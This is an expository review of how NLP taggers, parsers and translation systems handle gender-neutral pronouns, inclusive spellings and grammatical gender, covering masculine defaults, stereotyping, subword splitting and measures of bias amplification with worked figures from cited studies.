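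The perfect score may not hold for real uses of "hen", because Björklund and Devinney made the test sentences by the same replacement method as the training sentences. Swedes who write "hen" may use it in sentences that differ from 1990s sentences about a "she" or a "he", for example when they discuss the word itself.

The parser benefited less than the tagger. With the 227 sentences, the share of correct relations for "hen" rose by 8.5 points and LAS by 4.0, while the share of correct heads rose by only 1.7. Björklund and Devinney point out that nouns and pronouns often play similar grammatical roles. If the tagger calls "hen" a noun in "Hen called a doctor", the parser can still attach it to "called" but is apparently more likely to choose the wrong relation, such as object instead of subject.

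These gains involve few words. Björklund and Devinney give the number of occurrences of "hen" in the parsing test as 1,266, but their percentages fit a total of 176. If 176 is right, the version with 227 extra sentences corrected a net 15 relations, and only 7 more words had both the right head and the right relation. The gain of 7 could more easily be due to chance than the gain of 15. They also did not report how the parser handled "hon" and "han" in the same sentences, so it is unclear how much of a disadvantage "hen" still has.

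Replacing pronouns is harder in languages with more agreement. In Swedish, changing "han" to "hen" doesn't require changing any other word in the sentence. French "il" can refer to a man or a hammer, so a program replacing it with the neutral pronoun "iel" would first have to work out which one it refers to, and then change any adjectives that agree with the pronoun.

### Inclusive spellings in French and German

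Inclusive spelling is a bigger problem than missing pronouns, which a developer can add to a list. It can change almost any noun for a person, along with the noun's articles and adjectives. A French writer who doesn't want to use the masculine "étudiant" for students in general may write "étudiant·e", "étudiant(e)" or "étudiant-e".

Grouin (2022), in *Impact du français inclusif sur les outils du TAL*, tested two taggers, TreeTagger (1994) and spaCy's small French model, on short extracts from political speeches and government websites. The extracts contained 56 inclusive passages, which Grouin also rewrote in standard French. The table gives the number of tagging errors and words tested.

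| Type of wording | Example | TreeTagger, inclusive | TreeTagger, standard | spaCy, inclusive | spaCy, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forms | "toutes et tous" | 16 of 147 | 15 of 111 | 9 of 147 | 8 of 111 |
| Combined endings | "étudiant·e" | 8 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Feminine job titles | "autrice" | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| New neutral forms | "sénataire" | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

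Over all the passages, TreeTagger's error rate was 15.3% on inclusive French and 12.8% on standard French. For spaCy the figures were 15.8% and 11.4%. (Grouin's summary mentions a rise of 3 to 7 points, but these totals give 2.5 and 4.4.)

The averages understate the problem, because most of the inclusive text is ordinary words such as "toutes et tous" ("all", in the feminine and the masculine), which were not difficult for either tagger. Without that category, TreeTagger made 11 errors in 30 words instead of 3, and spaCy made 18 instead of 8. In "tout(e) étudiant(e)" ("every student"), for instance, TreeTagger labelled the first word as a noun and the second as an adjective. Thirty words are enough to show that the taggers mislabel unfamiliar spellings, but far too few to estimate how often. Grouin also made up the new neutral forms, after finding none in the speeches and public data.

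Lemmatisation, which reduces each word to its dictionary form, worsened more than tagging. TreeTagger's error rate rose from 1.4% to 16.4%, and it produced no dictionary form for words with combined endings. spaCy's error rate rose from 5.7% to 11.3%. spaCy turned "lecteur·ice" ("reader") into "lecteur·ic", so anyone searching a collection by dictionary form would miss the word. The dictionary form of a French noun is by convention the masculine singular, which Grouin notes is questionable for writers trying to avoid the generic masculine.

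Grouin also trained four models to find named entities, such as people, places and organisations. The best model's precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 0.92 on standard French and 0.85 on inclusive French. The text contained only 39 entities, so a few extra mistakes would account for the drop. Only one entity, an association of former student vice-presidents of universities, had an inclusive spelling. Three of the models missed it, and the fourth found part of the name and labelled it as a job.

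One way around the problem is to rewrite inclusive French as standard French before tagging it. Lerner and Grouin (2024), in *Inclure*, trained a model to do this on 69,000 pairs of sentences. On Grouin's extracts, its output scored 94.6 out of 100 for overlap with the standard version, compared with 79.9 for the unchanged text. They did not test whether the rewriting improved the tags. The vocabulary of the language model they started from lacked the raised dot in "étudiant·e", so they had to replace it with a full stop. Rewriting also removes the feminine form that the writer chose to include, which may not matter for finding place names, but researchers studying inclusive language would need that form.

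Kupietz (2026) maintains a tool for KorAP, a platform for searching large collections of German text. The tool finds gender-inclusive forms in text that a tagger has already labelled and corrects their tags, dictionary forms and grammatical features. It leaves the writer's spelling and all other words unchanged.

The tool recognises six ways of writing a noun such as "teacher", including "Lehrer*in", "Lehrer:in" and "LehrerIn". It labels the gender of forms with a star, colon or underscore as "feminine, masculine, non-binary" and that of the others as "masculine, feminine". It gives "Lehrer*in" as the dictionary form of "Lehrer*innen", which avoids the masculine default that Grouin questions in French. It also handles articles such as "jede*r" ("every") and lists more than two dozen sets of neopronouns, such as "xier" and "dey".

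A list ignores context, so it can mislabel existing words that look like neopronouns. Kupietz leaves out "dem", "deren" and "denen" because they are common German words, but includes "per", which is also a preposition. As described, the tool would label "per" as a pronoun even in "per Post" ("by post"). The list also contains "mensch", and matching ignores capitalization, so the noun "Mensch" ("human being") seems to be at risk of the same error.

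The tool does not yet handle adjectives such as "begeisterte*n" ("enthusiastic"), which make up about 5% of the gender-inclusive words in such phrases. Kupietz gives no error rates. A parser can benefit from the corrected tags only if the tool runs first. A dataset called Lou tests how the same German spellings affect text classifiers.

### Neutral pronouns in language models

Some people object that neutral pronouns are hard to read. An eye-tracking study by Vergoossen and colleagues found no evidence that Swedish speakers needed more effort for "hen" than for "hon" or "han". Brandl and colleagues gave the same 384 pairs of sentences to a Swedish language model, and English and Danish translations to similar models. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words that actually occur. For a text of N words it is roughly

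perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | the other words)).

Perplexity was 1.8 times as high with "hen" as with the gendered pronouns. In English the factor was 1.49 for singular "they" and 2.37 for "xe", and in Danish it was 1.21 for "de" ("they") and 3.35 for the neopronoun "høn". All these differences were statistically significant.

Models assign low probabilities to rare words, so high perplexity alone does not show that a model will make more mistakes. Brandl and colleagues therefore tested two tasks as well. In the first, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Neutral pronouns mostly lowered accuracy by about a percentage point or less, and replacing full stops with exclamation marks had a similar effect. The main exception was "høn", which lowered one model's accuracy from 80.2% to 75.5%. Many of these decisions probably don't depend on the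 pronoun.

The second task was coreference resolution, which means working out who a pronoun refers to. On 720 English sentences, the program NeuralCoref linked "he" to the right person 43.8% of the time, "she" 42.9%, "they" 27.9% and "xe" 0%. In most cases it did not link "xe" to anything.

Wrong tags may be part of the reason. NeuralCoref uses spaCy's tags and parses to decide which words could refer to someone, so a "xe" with the wrong tag might never become a candidate. Brandl and colleagues did not test this explanation. The score of a Danish coreference program fell much less, from 0.64 to 0.62 for "høn", but its test set was not specifically about pronouns.

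### Hebrew verbs that hide their gender

Hebrew can cause the opposite problem, in which the word is familiar but its spelling does not show its gender. Hebrew writers usually omit vowel marks, so "amarta" ("you said", to a man) and "amart" (to a woman) are spelled the same, as are "rotze" and "rotza", the masculine and feminine forms of "wants". Many other verb forms do differ in writing, including "he wrote" and "she wrote".

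A tagger that labels grammatical gender has to choose one even when the text leaves it unclear. Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2024) warn in *MRL Parsing Without Tears* that their Hebrew parser may choose according to stereotypical gender roles, because it builds on a language model trained on unfiltered text. The parser uses separate classifiers to predict the gender and the syntactic tree, so a wrong gender does not lead to a wrong tree, whereas in a classical pipeline it could.

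Shmidman and colleagues did not measure how often the parser relies on stereotypes. Their score of 95.6 for grammatical features combines gender with number, person and tense. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for any other Hebrew tagger or parser. The closest evidence comes from programs that restore the missing vowel marks, which also have to choose between "amarta" and "amart". *Restoring Hebrew Diacritics Without a Dictionary*, a 2021 paper on one such program, mentions that work to measure its gender bias had begun.

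*D-Nikud* (2024) describes another of these programs and reports that it restored 90.8% of words without error on a general test set, which contains mostly masculine language, and 88.5% on texts in the feminine. Arabic writers also leave out most vowels, and *Improving Arabic Diacritization by Learning to Diacritize and Translate* (Thompson and Alshehri, 2021) reports error rates 9.5% to 30.3% higher for feminine words than for masculine ones.

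Neither result shows stereotyping, since a program could do worse on feminine forms just because they are rarer in its training text, whatever the sentence is about. A researcher could test for stereotyping by writing Hebrew sentences such as "You repaired the engine" and "You cooked dinner", whose verbs are spelled the same for both genders, and counting how often the tagger labels each verb as feminine. This test would measure what Shah and colleagues call an outcome disparity.

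Writers sometimes leave gender ambiguous on purpose. According to The Jewish Independent's *Hebrew is changing to become compatible with gender justice*, style guides for inclusive Hebrew recommend forms that can be read as either masculine or feminine. If a tagger picks one gender for such a form, it adds information that the writer chose to leave out. *Nakdan* (2020) describes a more cautious program for restoring vowels, which lists the alternatives for each word in order of probability and lets the user choose.

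### How translation systems handle neopronouns

Neural translation systems can also misread new pronouns, even without a tagger. In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL. They wrote 20 sentence templates, half about people in various occupations and half about people called Olivia or Liam. They filled these with "he", "she", "they", the neopronouns "xe" and "ey", and three more unusual pronouns, one based on a noun ("vam", from "vampire"), one on an emoji and one on the number 0. Native speakers then judged the translations into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian.

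The systems translated "he", "she" and "they" about 90% of the time and almost never copied them unchanged. They copied "xe", "ey" and "vam" in about 58% of cases, and the number used as a pronoun in 74%. Some German translations treated the pronoun as a noun or a name, as a tagger might. "Olivia found eir ring" became "Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring", as though "Eir" were a type of ring. In another sentence, "vam" was capitalized, as nouns and names are in German.

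When the systems did translate "xe" or "ey", they chose a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. They handled "they" better, choosing a neutral pronoun in 65% of the cases where they translated it as an existing singular pronoun in the other language. But only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical.

Some of these languages have no established neutral pronoun, which makes a good translation difficult even for a person. English does have one, singular "they". Lauscher and colleagues tested translation from Danish into English with 48 sentences, and the systems never used "they" for the Danish neutral pronoun "hen". The systems translated "hen" as "he" in about 72% of cases.

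It is less clear what the systems should do instead. Lauscher and colleagues asked fewer than 50 people, reached mostly through LGBTQ+ groups, how they would like a system to translate their own or their friends' pronouns. The most popular choice was a pronoun in the other language that expresses the same identity, but many preferred a translation that avoids pronouns. Some wanted the original pronoun copied, so copying "xe" is not always a mistake. Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users choose where possible and otherwise using gender-neutral wording.

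These results are more than three years old, and newer translation tests do not necessarily cover singular "they" or neopronouns. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tested four language models on translation from English into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, but included only "he" and "she", an omission acknowledged in the paper.

Newer tests of neopronouns in English give mixed results. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that nearly all the language models it tested tended to replace neopronouns with "he" or "she", especially GPT-2 and several open models. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) told five models a person's pronouns, then asked them to fill a gap in a sentence. An earlier study had found an average accuracy of 7.6% on neopronouns in this task. GPT-4o scored between 95% and 99% on each of eight neopronouns,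 and Claude 4 Sonnet between 93% and 100%. Qwen-Turbo, a smaller model, scored between 49% and 74%, compared with its 89% for "he" and "she".

Even the high scores don't show that these models could translate neopronouns well. The prompt lists every form of the pronoun, so the model only has to pick the right one. To translate "xe" into German, a model would have to choose among the two dozen or more sets on Kupietz's list, or avoid the pronoun.

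## How a translation system decides on a gender

A neural translation model settles a person's gender whenever it picks between the masculine and feminine forms of a word. At each position i, it computes

p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, s),

the probability of each possible next word tᵢ, given the source sentence s and the words it has already produced.

Two sentences illustrate what affects this probability. The Turkish "O bir doktor" can mean "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor" and contains no cue to the person's gender. The English "The doctor finished her shift" contains one cue, the word "her".

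### Without a cue, the training text decides

English puts the pronoun first, so the model has to choose between "He" and "She" before producing any other word. Only the Turkish sentence can influence the choice, and its only informative word is "doktor".

Suppose, with invented figures, that the training text contains 100 such sentences about doctors, and that human translators wrote "he" in 80 of them and "she" in 20. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct words. If the model gives "he" the probability p, its loss on these pronouns is

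L(p) = −80 log p − 20 log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest when 80/p = 20/(1 − p), so p = 0.8. Training turns the proportions in the text into probabilities, so a program that always outputs the most probable word writes "He is a doctor" every time.

A real model rarely sees the same sentence 100 times. It also learns from sentences about similar occupations and from how common "he" is overall. *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation* (Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports an imbalance between "his" and "her" in 4.8 million pairs of French and English sentences. French "son" can mean "his", "her" or "its" because it agrees with the thing owned, not the owner. It corresponded to "his" in 18.3% of cases and to "her" in 6.4%.

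In a follow-up, *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) show how such an imbalance affects translations. They trained a translation model on this text and a language model on the English half, which predicts the next word without seeing any French. Their 3,394 test sentences all follow the pattern "La boulangère a terminé son travail" ("The baker has finished her work"). They gave both models the English words up to "finished" and recorded the average probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word.

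| Gender shown by the French subject | Language model: "his" | Language model: "her" | Translation model: "his" | Translation model: "her" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("l'artiste") | 0.109 | 0.016 | 0.485 | 0.074 |
| Masculine article and noun ("le boulanger") | 0.158 | 0.022 | 0.589 | 0.037 |
| Feminine article and noun ("la boulangère") | 0.158 | 0.022 | 0.278 | 0.216 |
| Feminine article only ("la cinéaste") | 0.098 | 0.022 | 0.213 | 0.248 |

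When the French sentence did not indicate gender, the language model favoured "his" over "her" by 6.8 to 1 and the translation model by 6.6 to 1. The French source made both pronouns more probable, because "son" is translated with a possessive, but it hardly changed the ratio. The translation model's preference for "his" was therefore about as strong as expected from English text alone.

### How a cue can overrule the preference

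"The doctor finished her shift" can become "El médico terminó su turno" or "La médica terminó su turno" in Spanish. "Su" means both "his" and "her", so only the article and the noun show the doctor's gender. The article comes first, so the model needs to use "her" to choose the first word of the translation correctly.

In the encoder, self-attention adds a weighted mixture of the other words' representations to each word's own, so the representation of "doctor" can include information from "her". The decoder then draws on the English words through a second set of weights, called cross-attention. It can get the gender from "doctor", if the encoder has put it there, or directly from "her". Once the decoder has produced "La", the article is also a cue for choosing "médica".

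The model also has to link the pronoun to the right word. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives the example of "it", which becomes "il" in French if it refers to a monkey and "elle" if it refers to a banana.

Even a correctly linked cue may be too weak. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the feminine article are

p(La | s) / p(El | s) = [p(La) / p(El)] × [p(s | La) / p(s | El)].

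The gender a translation model chooses depends on how probable each gender is before the model processes the source text, and on how strongly the evidence in that text favours one of them. If "El" starts out seven times as probable as "La", the evidence has to favour "La" by more than seven to one for the model to choose "La".

The French results can be read in this way. With "la boulangère", the odds in favour of "his" fell from 7.2 to 1 in the language model to 1.3 to 1 in the translation model. The French cues reduced the odds by a factor of about 5.6, which left "his" slightly more probable than "her". With "la cinéaste", the cue reduced the odds by a slightly smaller factor, about 5.2, but the language model favoured "his" by only 4.5 to 1, so "her" became more probable. These are ratios of average probabilities, so they describe individual sentences only roughly.

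### Where researchers have found gender inside the model

In 2021, Wisniewski and colleagues considered three ways gender could reach the English pronoun: directly from the French noun, through the English noun, or through "son". To find where the model stores gender, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from the model's internal representation of a single word. If a probe succeeds, the representation contains information about that property.

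The probes could predict the subject's gender from almost all the representations. Using the representation of "son", their accuracy was about 81% after the first encoder layer and 90% after the last. Even using the representation of the full stop, it was 86% after the last layer. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about half the time, as expected. Yet the system itself produced the right pronoun in only 52.4% of its translations (78.5% for masculine subjects and 26.3% for feminine ones).

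Wisniewski and colleagues then tested whether the model used the gender stored in "son". They replaced its representation with one from a sentence about a female pharmacist and let the translation continue. The share of translations with "her" rose only from 13.4% to 17.3%. The model seems to make little use of the gender in "son", but the test left the representations of the other French words unchanged, and the probes had found gender in those too. Replacing all the representations at once would have been a stronger test.

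Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, studied whether the design of a multilingual system affects its gender bias. They trained two systems on the same European Parliament proceedings in English, German, Spanish and French. One used a single encoder and decoder for all four languages, and the other used a separate encoder and decoder for each.

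They tested the systems on WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. A typical sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", in which "her" refers to the doctor. The system with separate parts chose the right gender more often in German (56.3% against 53.9%) and Spanish (54.2% against 51.7%), but the difference in French was only 0.3 percentage points.

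A classifier could also predict gender better from the separate encoders' representations of "The" and the occupation than from the shared encoder's. When choosing the article, the shared system relied more on those two words and less on the rest of the sentence, which contains the pronoun. Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that it helps both to encode more information about gender and to attend to more of the sentence. This is plausible, but they compared only a few systems. The bilingual system for German reached 64.1%, better than either multilingual design, while the bilingual systems for Spanish and French did worse than both.

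A model can also contain information about gender that doesn't determine its output. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) found cases in which a probe could identify a speaker's gender from a speech translation model's internal representations, but the model still used the wrong gendered form.

In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used open models on pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in "he" and "she". They counted a pair as correct only if both Italian translations had the right gender. OPUS-MT got 6.1% of pairs right, NLLB-200 30.2% and mBART 38.5%. All three models changed "il bibliotecario" to "la bibliotecaria" when the librarian's pronoun changed from "he" to "she", but none ever produced "la meccanica" for a female mechanic.

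Manna and colleagues also measured how much the encoder's representation of the occupation attended to the pronoun. In OPUS-MT, a single attention head in the second layer stood out, a head being one of several sets of weights that work in parallel. In the two better models, several heads in deeper layers were involved. Attention to "she" was generally more concentrated than attention to "he", as one might expect if a masculine form needs no cue. But Manna and colleagues looked only at correct pairs, in which most of the women had occupations associated with women, and they caution that attention weights don't show what caused a translation.

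A later experiment supports that caution. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a language model with no separate encoder. Further training on multilingual text, including translations, raised one head's attention to feminine pronouns from 0.11 to 0.17, but the share of correct pairs fell from 13.1% to 12.3%. Training the model to follow translation instructions then raised attention only to 0.19, while the share of correct pairs rose to 36.7%. More attention to the cue was evidently not enough to change the output.

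### Too few feminine examples

Feminine forms are rarer than masculine ones in most training text. In *How to Split*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2021) checked about 2,000 pairs of masculine and feminine forms in each of two languages, French and Italian, using a collection of translated TED talks. The feminine form was rarer in over 86% of pairs. In Italian, the masculine "chiesto" ("asked") occurred 884 times and the feminine "chiesta" 36 times. The exceptions included words for "pregnant", "nurses" and "raped".

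The imbalance creates a preference for masculine forms and can also make the model slower to learn from cues. A model that predicts "his" by default is usually right, so sentences about men do little to train it to use the French subject. In their 2022 paper, Wisniewski and colleagues measured the gradients, the adjustments that a training step would make to the model. In the encoder, the gradients for masculine sentences were 65% to 77% as large as those for feminine ones. Feminine sentences train the encoder more strongly to extract gender, but there are fewer of them.

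In a simplified model with one general preference and one cue, the push to use the cue is proportional to q(1 − q) once the model has learned the preference, where q is the share of feminine examples. With three masculine examples for every feminine one, the push is 75% of what it would be with balanced text. With 19 to one, which is conceivable for an occupation like "mechanic", it falls to 19%. This calculation suggests that the general imbalance between "his" and "her" would slow learning only a little, but that the imbalance for some occupations could slow it a great deal.

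To test whether weak gradients were the main problem, Wisniewski and colleagues added a penalty for wrong possessive pronouns during training. They probably were not, since accuracy on sentences with a feminine article rose by only 2 to 3 points. More training data seems to help more. mBART, which was trained on at least a hundred times as much English text, was right for 61% to 65% of these sentences, compared with about 32% for the team's own model. It still did better on sentences with a masculine article, at 73% to 84%.

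### How splitting words affects gender

Translation models don't store every word whole. The most common method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in the training text. Frequent words end up as one piece, while rare words stay in several. In the TED talks, "chiesto" remained whole but "chiesta" became "chie" and "sta". To produce the feminine form, the model has to get two predictions right:

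p(chiesta) = p(chie) × p(sta | chie).

*Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) found the same tendency in translations of the occupations in WinoMT. Feminine forms usually had more pieces than masculine ones. Forms that go against the stereotype also had more pieces than those that match it, though the difference was smaller. Both kinds of form probably have more pieces because they are rarer in the training text.

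Rare words have fewer training examples and are also split into more pieces, so comparing rare and common words can't show which of the two causes the errors. Gaido and colleagues separated these possible causes by training speech translation systems on identical data and changing only the method for splitting French or Italian words. Besides BPE, they tested splitting words into single characters, a newer statistical method (DPE), and two methods designed to find meaningful units such as stems and endings (Morfessor and LMVR).

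The table gives accuracy, in percent, for words whose gender is clear from the rest of the sentence. It also gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Method | French: feminine | French: masculine | French: BLEU | Italian: feminine | Italian: masculine | Italian: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 61.2 | 80.8 | 28.3 | 60.3 | 81.8 | 21.6 |
| Characters | 65.9 | 81.0 | 26.9 | 64.7 | 84.3 | 21.0 |
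| DPE | 66.2 | 80.9 | 27.6 | 59.3 | 82.6 | 21.8 |
| Morfessor | 63.0 | 81.0 | 27.7 | 56.9 | 79.6 | 21.6 |
| LMVR | 61.9 | 80.0 | 28.2 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 21.8 |

Splitting words into characters raised accuracy on feminine forms by more than 4 points over BPE in both languages, but it lowered overall translation quality. Accuracy on feminine forms was still at least 14 points lower than on masculine forms with every method, so splitting accounts for only part of the problem.

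The number of pieces doesn't explain the differences. BPE added the fewest extra pieces to French feminine forms and the most to Italian ones, yet it did poorly in both languages. After inspecting 50 translations from each system, Gaido and colleagues suggest that having the gender ending as a separate piece helps. DPE splits French "adoptée" ("adopted") into "adop", "t", "é" and "e", where the final "e" marks the feminine, while BPE splits it into "adop" and "tée". In Italian, where DPE brought no improvement, it splits "chiesta" just as BPE does. The explanation fits these examples but still needs a direct test.

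Splitting the source words into pieces can obscure gender too. In the 2022 French experiment, "her" was more probable than "his" (0.32 against 0.23) when a feminine noun was a single piece, but "his" was more probable (0.29 against 0.18) when the noun was split into four or more. "His" was more probable even after the ending "-euse", which occurred only in feminine nouns and should have been an excellent cue.

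### Cues outside the sentence, and cues lost in English

Many systems translate each sentence separately. In "Dr Ruiz washed her hands. The doctor then left", the second sentence has no gender cue. A system that receives only that sentence has to rely on its preference, as with "O bir doktor", although a human translator would know the doctor's gender from the previous sentence.

*Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) supplied missing context by adding a short prefix to each sentence before sending it to Google Translate. On speeches translated from English into French, BLEU rose from 39.0 to 39.95 for female speakers and from 39.3 to 39.95 for male speakers. The gap between the two groups was small to begin with, and BLEU covers every word, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from gender.

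More context helps only if the model uses it. The models that Manna and colleagues tested in 2025 often ignored a pronoun in the same sentence, so they might well ignore one in the previous sentence.

Translating through English can also lose a gender cue. Developers may do this because they have little text that pairs, say, French with Turkish, but plenty that pairs each with English. The French "La boulangère est arrivée" specifies a female baker, but the English "The baker has arrived" drops the gender. A second system translating the English into Italian then has to pick a gender without that cue, and may well produce the masculine "Il panettiere è arrivato".

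The 2022 test set gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. The French subject showed the person's gender in about 92% of sentences, but the English noun did so in only 5.5%. The word "his" or "her" in the test sentences would preserve the gender, but a sentence without a pronoun would usually lose it. The test set consists of occupations in a fixed sentence pattern, so the loss in ordinary text could be quite different.

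Translating through English can also add a false cue. If the first system turns "O bir doktor" into "He is a doctor", the second receives a masculine pronoun. The better the second system follows cues, the more reliably it will produce a male doctor in Spanish, even though the Turkish didn't specify a gender. Multilingual systems can avoid the intermediate English text. The shared design that Costa-jussà and colleagues tested can translate between two languages that weren't paired in its training data, though this doesn't guarantee that it preserves gender.

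### Masculine default or stereotype

A system with a masculine default uses masculine forms whatever the occupation, while a system that stereotypes uses the gender it associates with the occupation. Both tendencies usually lead to a masculine form for a doctor, so "He is a doctor" doesn't show which one produced it. The results differ for an occupation associated with women. A system with a masculine default would translate Turkish "O bir hemşire" as "He is a nurse", while one that stereotypes would translate it as "She is a nurse".

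Sentences with a gendered pronoun allow a fuller comparison of the masculine default and stereotyping. A system that always used the masculine would be right whenever the pronoun is "he" and wrong whenever it is "she". A system that relied only on stereotypes would be right whenever the pronoun matches the occupation's usual gender. The table rearranges Manna and colleagues' 2025 results for translation into Italian, in percent correct. "Men's" and "women's" occupations are those in which most workers in the United States are men or women, respectively.

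| Model | Men's occupation, "he" | Women's occupation, "he" | Women's occupation, "she" | Men's occupation, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 77.3 | 59.1 | 34.1 | 9.2 |
| NLLB-200 | 87.4 | 70.4 | 62.5 | 24.2 |
| mBART | 92.2 | 71.9 | 61.0 | 35.9 |

All three models showed both tendencies. They were less accurate when the pronoun went against the stereotype. But even for women's occupations, they did better with "he" than with "she", the opposite of what stereotyping alone would produce, so the masculine default was the stronger tendency. It was strongest in OPUS-MT, whose accuracy averaged 47 points higher for "he" than for "she", compared with 36 points for NLLB-200 and 34 for mBART.

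Renduchintala and Williams (2021) found a similar pattern in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*. They translated English sentences such as "My sister is a carpenter" into 20 languages. A large multilingual model was most accurate in German (73%) and least accurate in Urdu (44%). Accuracy was higher for men in every language, and it fell more for women in men's occupations than for men in women's occupations.

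Renduchintala and Williams doubt that word frequency can fully explain this, because cues such as "mother" and "her" are common words. But the system has to produce the feminine form of the occupation in the target language, and that form may be rare.

A system can follow cues well and still default to the masculine. In their 2021 study, Wisniewski and colleagues also tested eTranslation, the European Commission's system. It chose the right pronoun for over 91% of sentences in which the French showed the gender. When the French didn't show it, the system wrote "his" 94% of the time. In their 2026 study, Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and at least three quarters of the gendered translations were masculine, although the test includes many women's occupations.

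Some errors come from neither tendency. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that systems sometimes made male guards feminine, although the test classifies guarding as a men's occupation. They point to Spanish "la guardia", which is grammatically feminine. French "cafetière" can mean either a woman who serves coffee or a coffee maker. Wisniewski and colleagues suspect that such double meanings explain why their system sometimes translated the French possessive "son" as "its" when it referred to a worker.

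## Why the output can be more skewed than the training data

A translation system may use masculine forms for doctors more often than the human translators whose work it learned from. Researchers call this bias amplification, and it corresponds to what Shah and colleagues call overamplification. Amplification is measured against the training data, so a system that exactly reproduced the gender proportions of very unequal data would show none, as the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains.

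### Two ways to measure amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known measure in *Men Also Like Shopping*, which is about programs that label images. For translation, let c(o, g) be the number of times that occupation o appears in gender g. The bias score is that gender's share:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′), summed over all genders g′

Write b\* for the score in the training text and b̃ for the score in the system's output. Amplification for one occupation is b̃ − b\*. The overall figure is an average over the set of occupations O:

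mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)]

The sum includes only the pairs where b\*(o, g) exceeds 1 divided by the number of genders. With two genders, these pairs match each occupation with its majority gender.

In Zhao and colleagues' training images, 66% of the people cooking were women. Their program labelled 84% of the people cooking in new images as women, an amplification of 0.18. The paper's abstract instead reports the gap between women's and men's shares, which rose from 33% to 68%. The average amplification over 212 activities was only 0.05, and fewer than half of the activities showed any.

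Wang and Russakovsky (2021) describe several problems with this measure in *Directional Bias Amplification*. One is that it ignores how common each gender is overall. In one image collection, 71% of the images showed men, but only 56% of the images with ovens did. Ovens were therefore linked to women, yet the measure counts them as linked to men because 56% is more than half. When a program labelled even fewer of the people near ovens as men, the measure recorded a fall in bias of 0.10, although the link with women had become stronger.

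The measure also can't show which label influenced the other. Men's share of the images labelled as containing keyboards rose from 70% to 83%. The program could have been predicting keyboards too often in images of men, or predicting men too often in images with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it predicted men too often. It labelled 78% of the people in images with keyboards as men, when the true figure was 70%, and it detected too few keyboards in images of men.

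Their own measure gives a separate result for each direction. In the notation of *DPA* (2024), which proposes a further measure, it is

BiasAmp = (1 / (|A||T|)) Σ [y Δ + (1 − y)(−Δ)],

summed over every gender a in A and every occupation t in T. Here y is 1 if a and t occur together more often than their overall frequencies would predict, and 0 otherwise. With a hat marking the system's output, the two directions are

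- occupation influences gender: Δ = P(â | t) − P(a | t)
- gender influences occupation: Δ = P(t̂ | a) − P(t | a)

In translation, the source text normally determines the occupation, so the influence of occupation on gender matters more than the influence of gender on occupation. An example of the latter would be a system translating "My sister is a doctor" as "Mi hermana es enfermera" ("My sister is a nurse").

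In translation, this correction can hide a masculine default. Suppose a training text mentions doctors and nurses equally often and uses masculine forms for 90% of the doctors and 60% of the nurses. Suppose also that a system trained on it uses masculine forms for everyone. Zhao and colleagues' measure gives (0.10 + 0.40) / 2, or 0.25. Wang and Russakovsky's measure treats nurses as linked to the feminine, since 60% is below the overall masculine share of 75%. It gives (0.10 − 0.40) / 2, or −0.15, which suggests that bias has fallen. It has fallen in the sense that gender no longer depends on occupation. But the translations no longer include any female doctors or nurses, and only the older measure reflects that.

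### Choosing the most probable form

Suppose 70% of the human translations of an ambiguous "doctor" are masculine, and the model has learned to give the masculine form a probability of 0.7. If the system always outputs the most probable form, 100% of its translations are masculine, and amplification is 0.30. If it instead samples, choosing each form at random according to its probability, about 70% are masculine and there is no amplification.

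When the system always picks the more probable form, amplification is 1 − p, where p is the majority form's share of the training text. Amplification is therefore greatest when the text is almost balanced. A masculine share of 51% produces an amplification of 0.49, while a share of 95% produces only 0.05.

Many systems can also sample at a lower "temperature" T, which makes probable words more probable still:

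p_T = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

If a model gives the masculine form a probability of 0.7 and the feminine form 0.3, sampling at a temperature of 1 produces the masculine form 70% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this share to 84%, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. Real output is less uniform than this, because the rest of the sentence also affects the probabilities.

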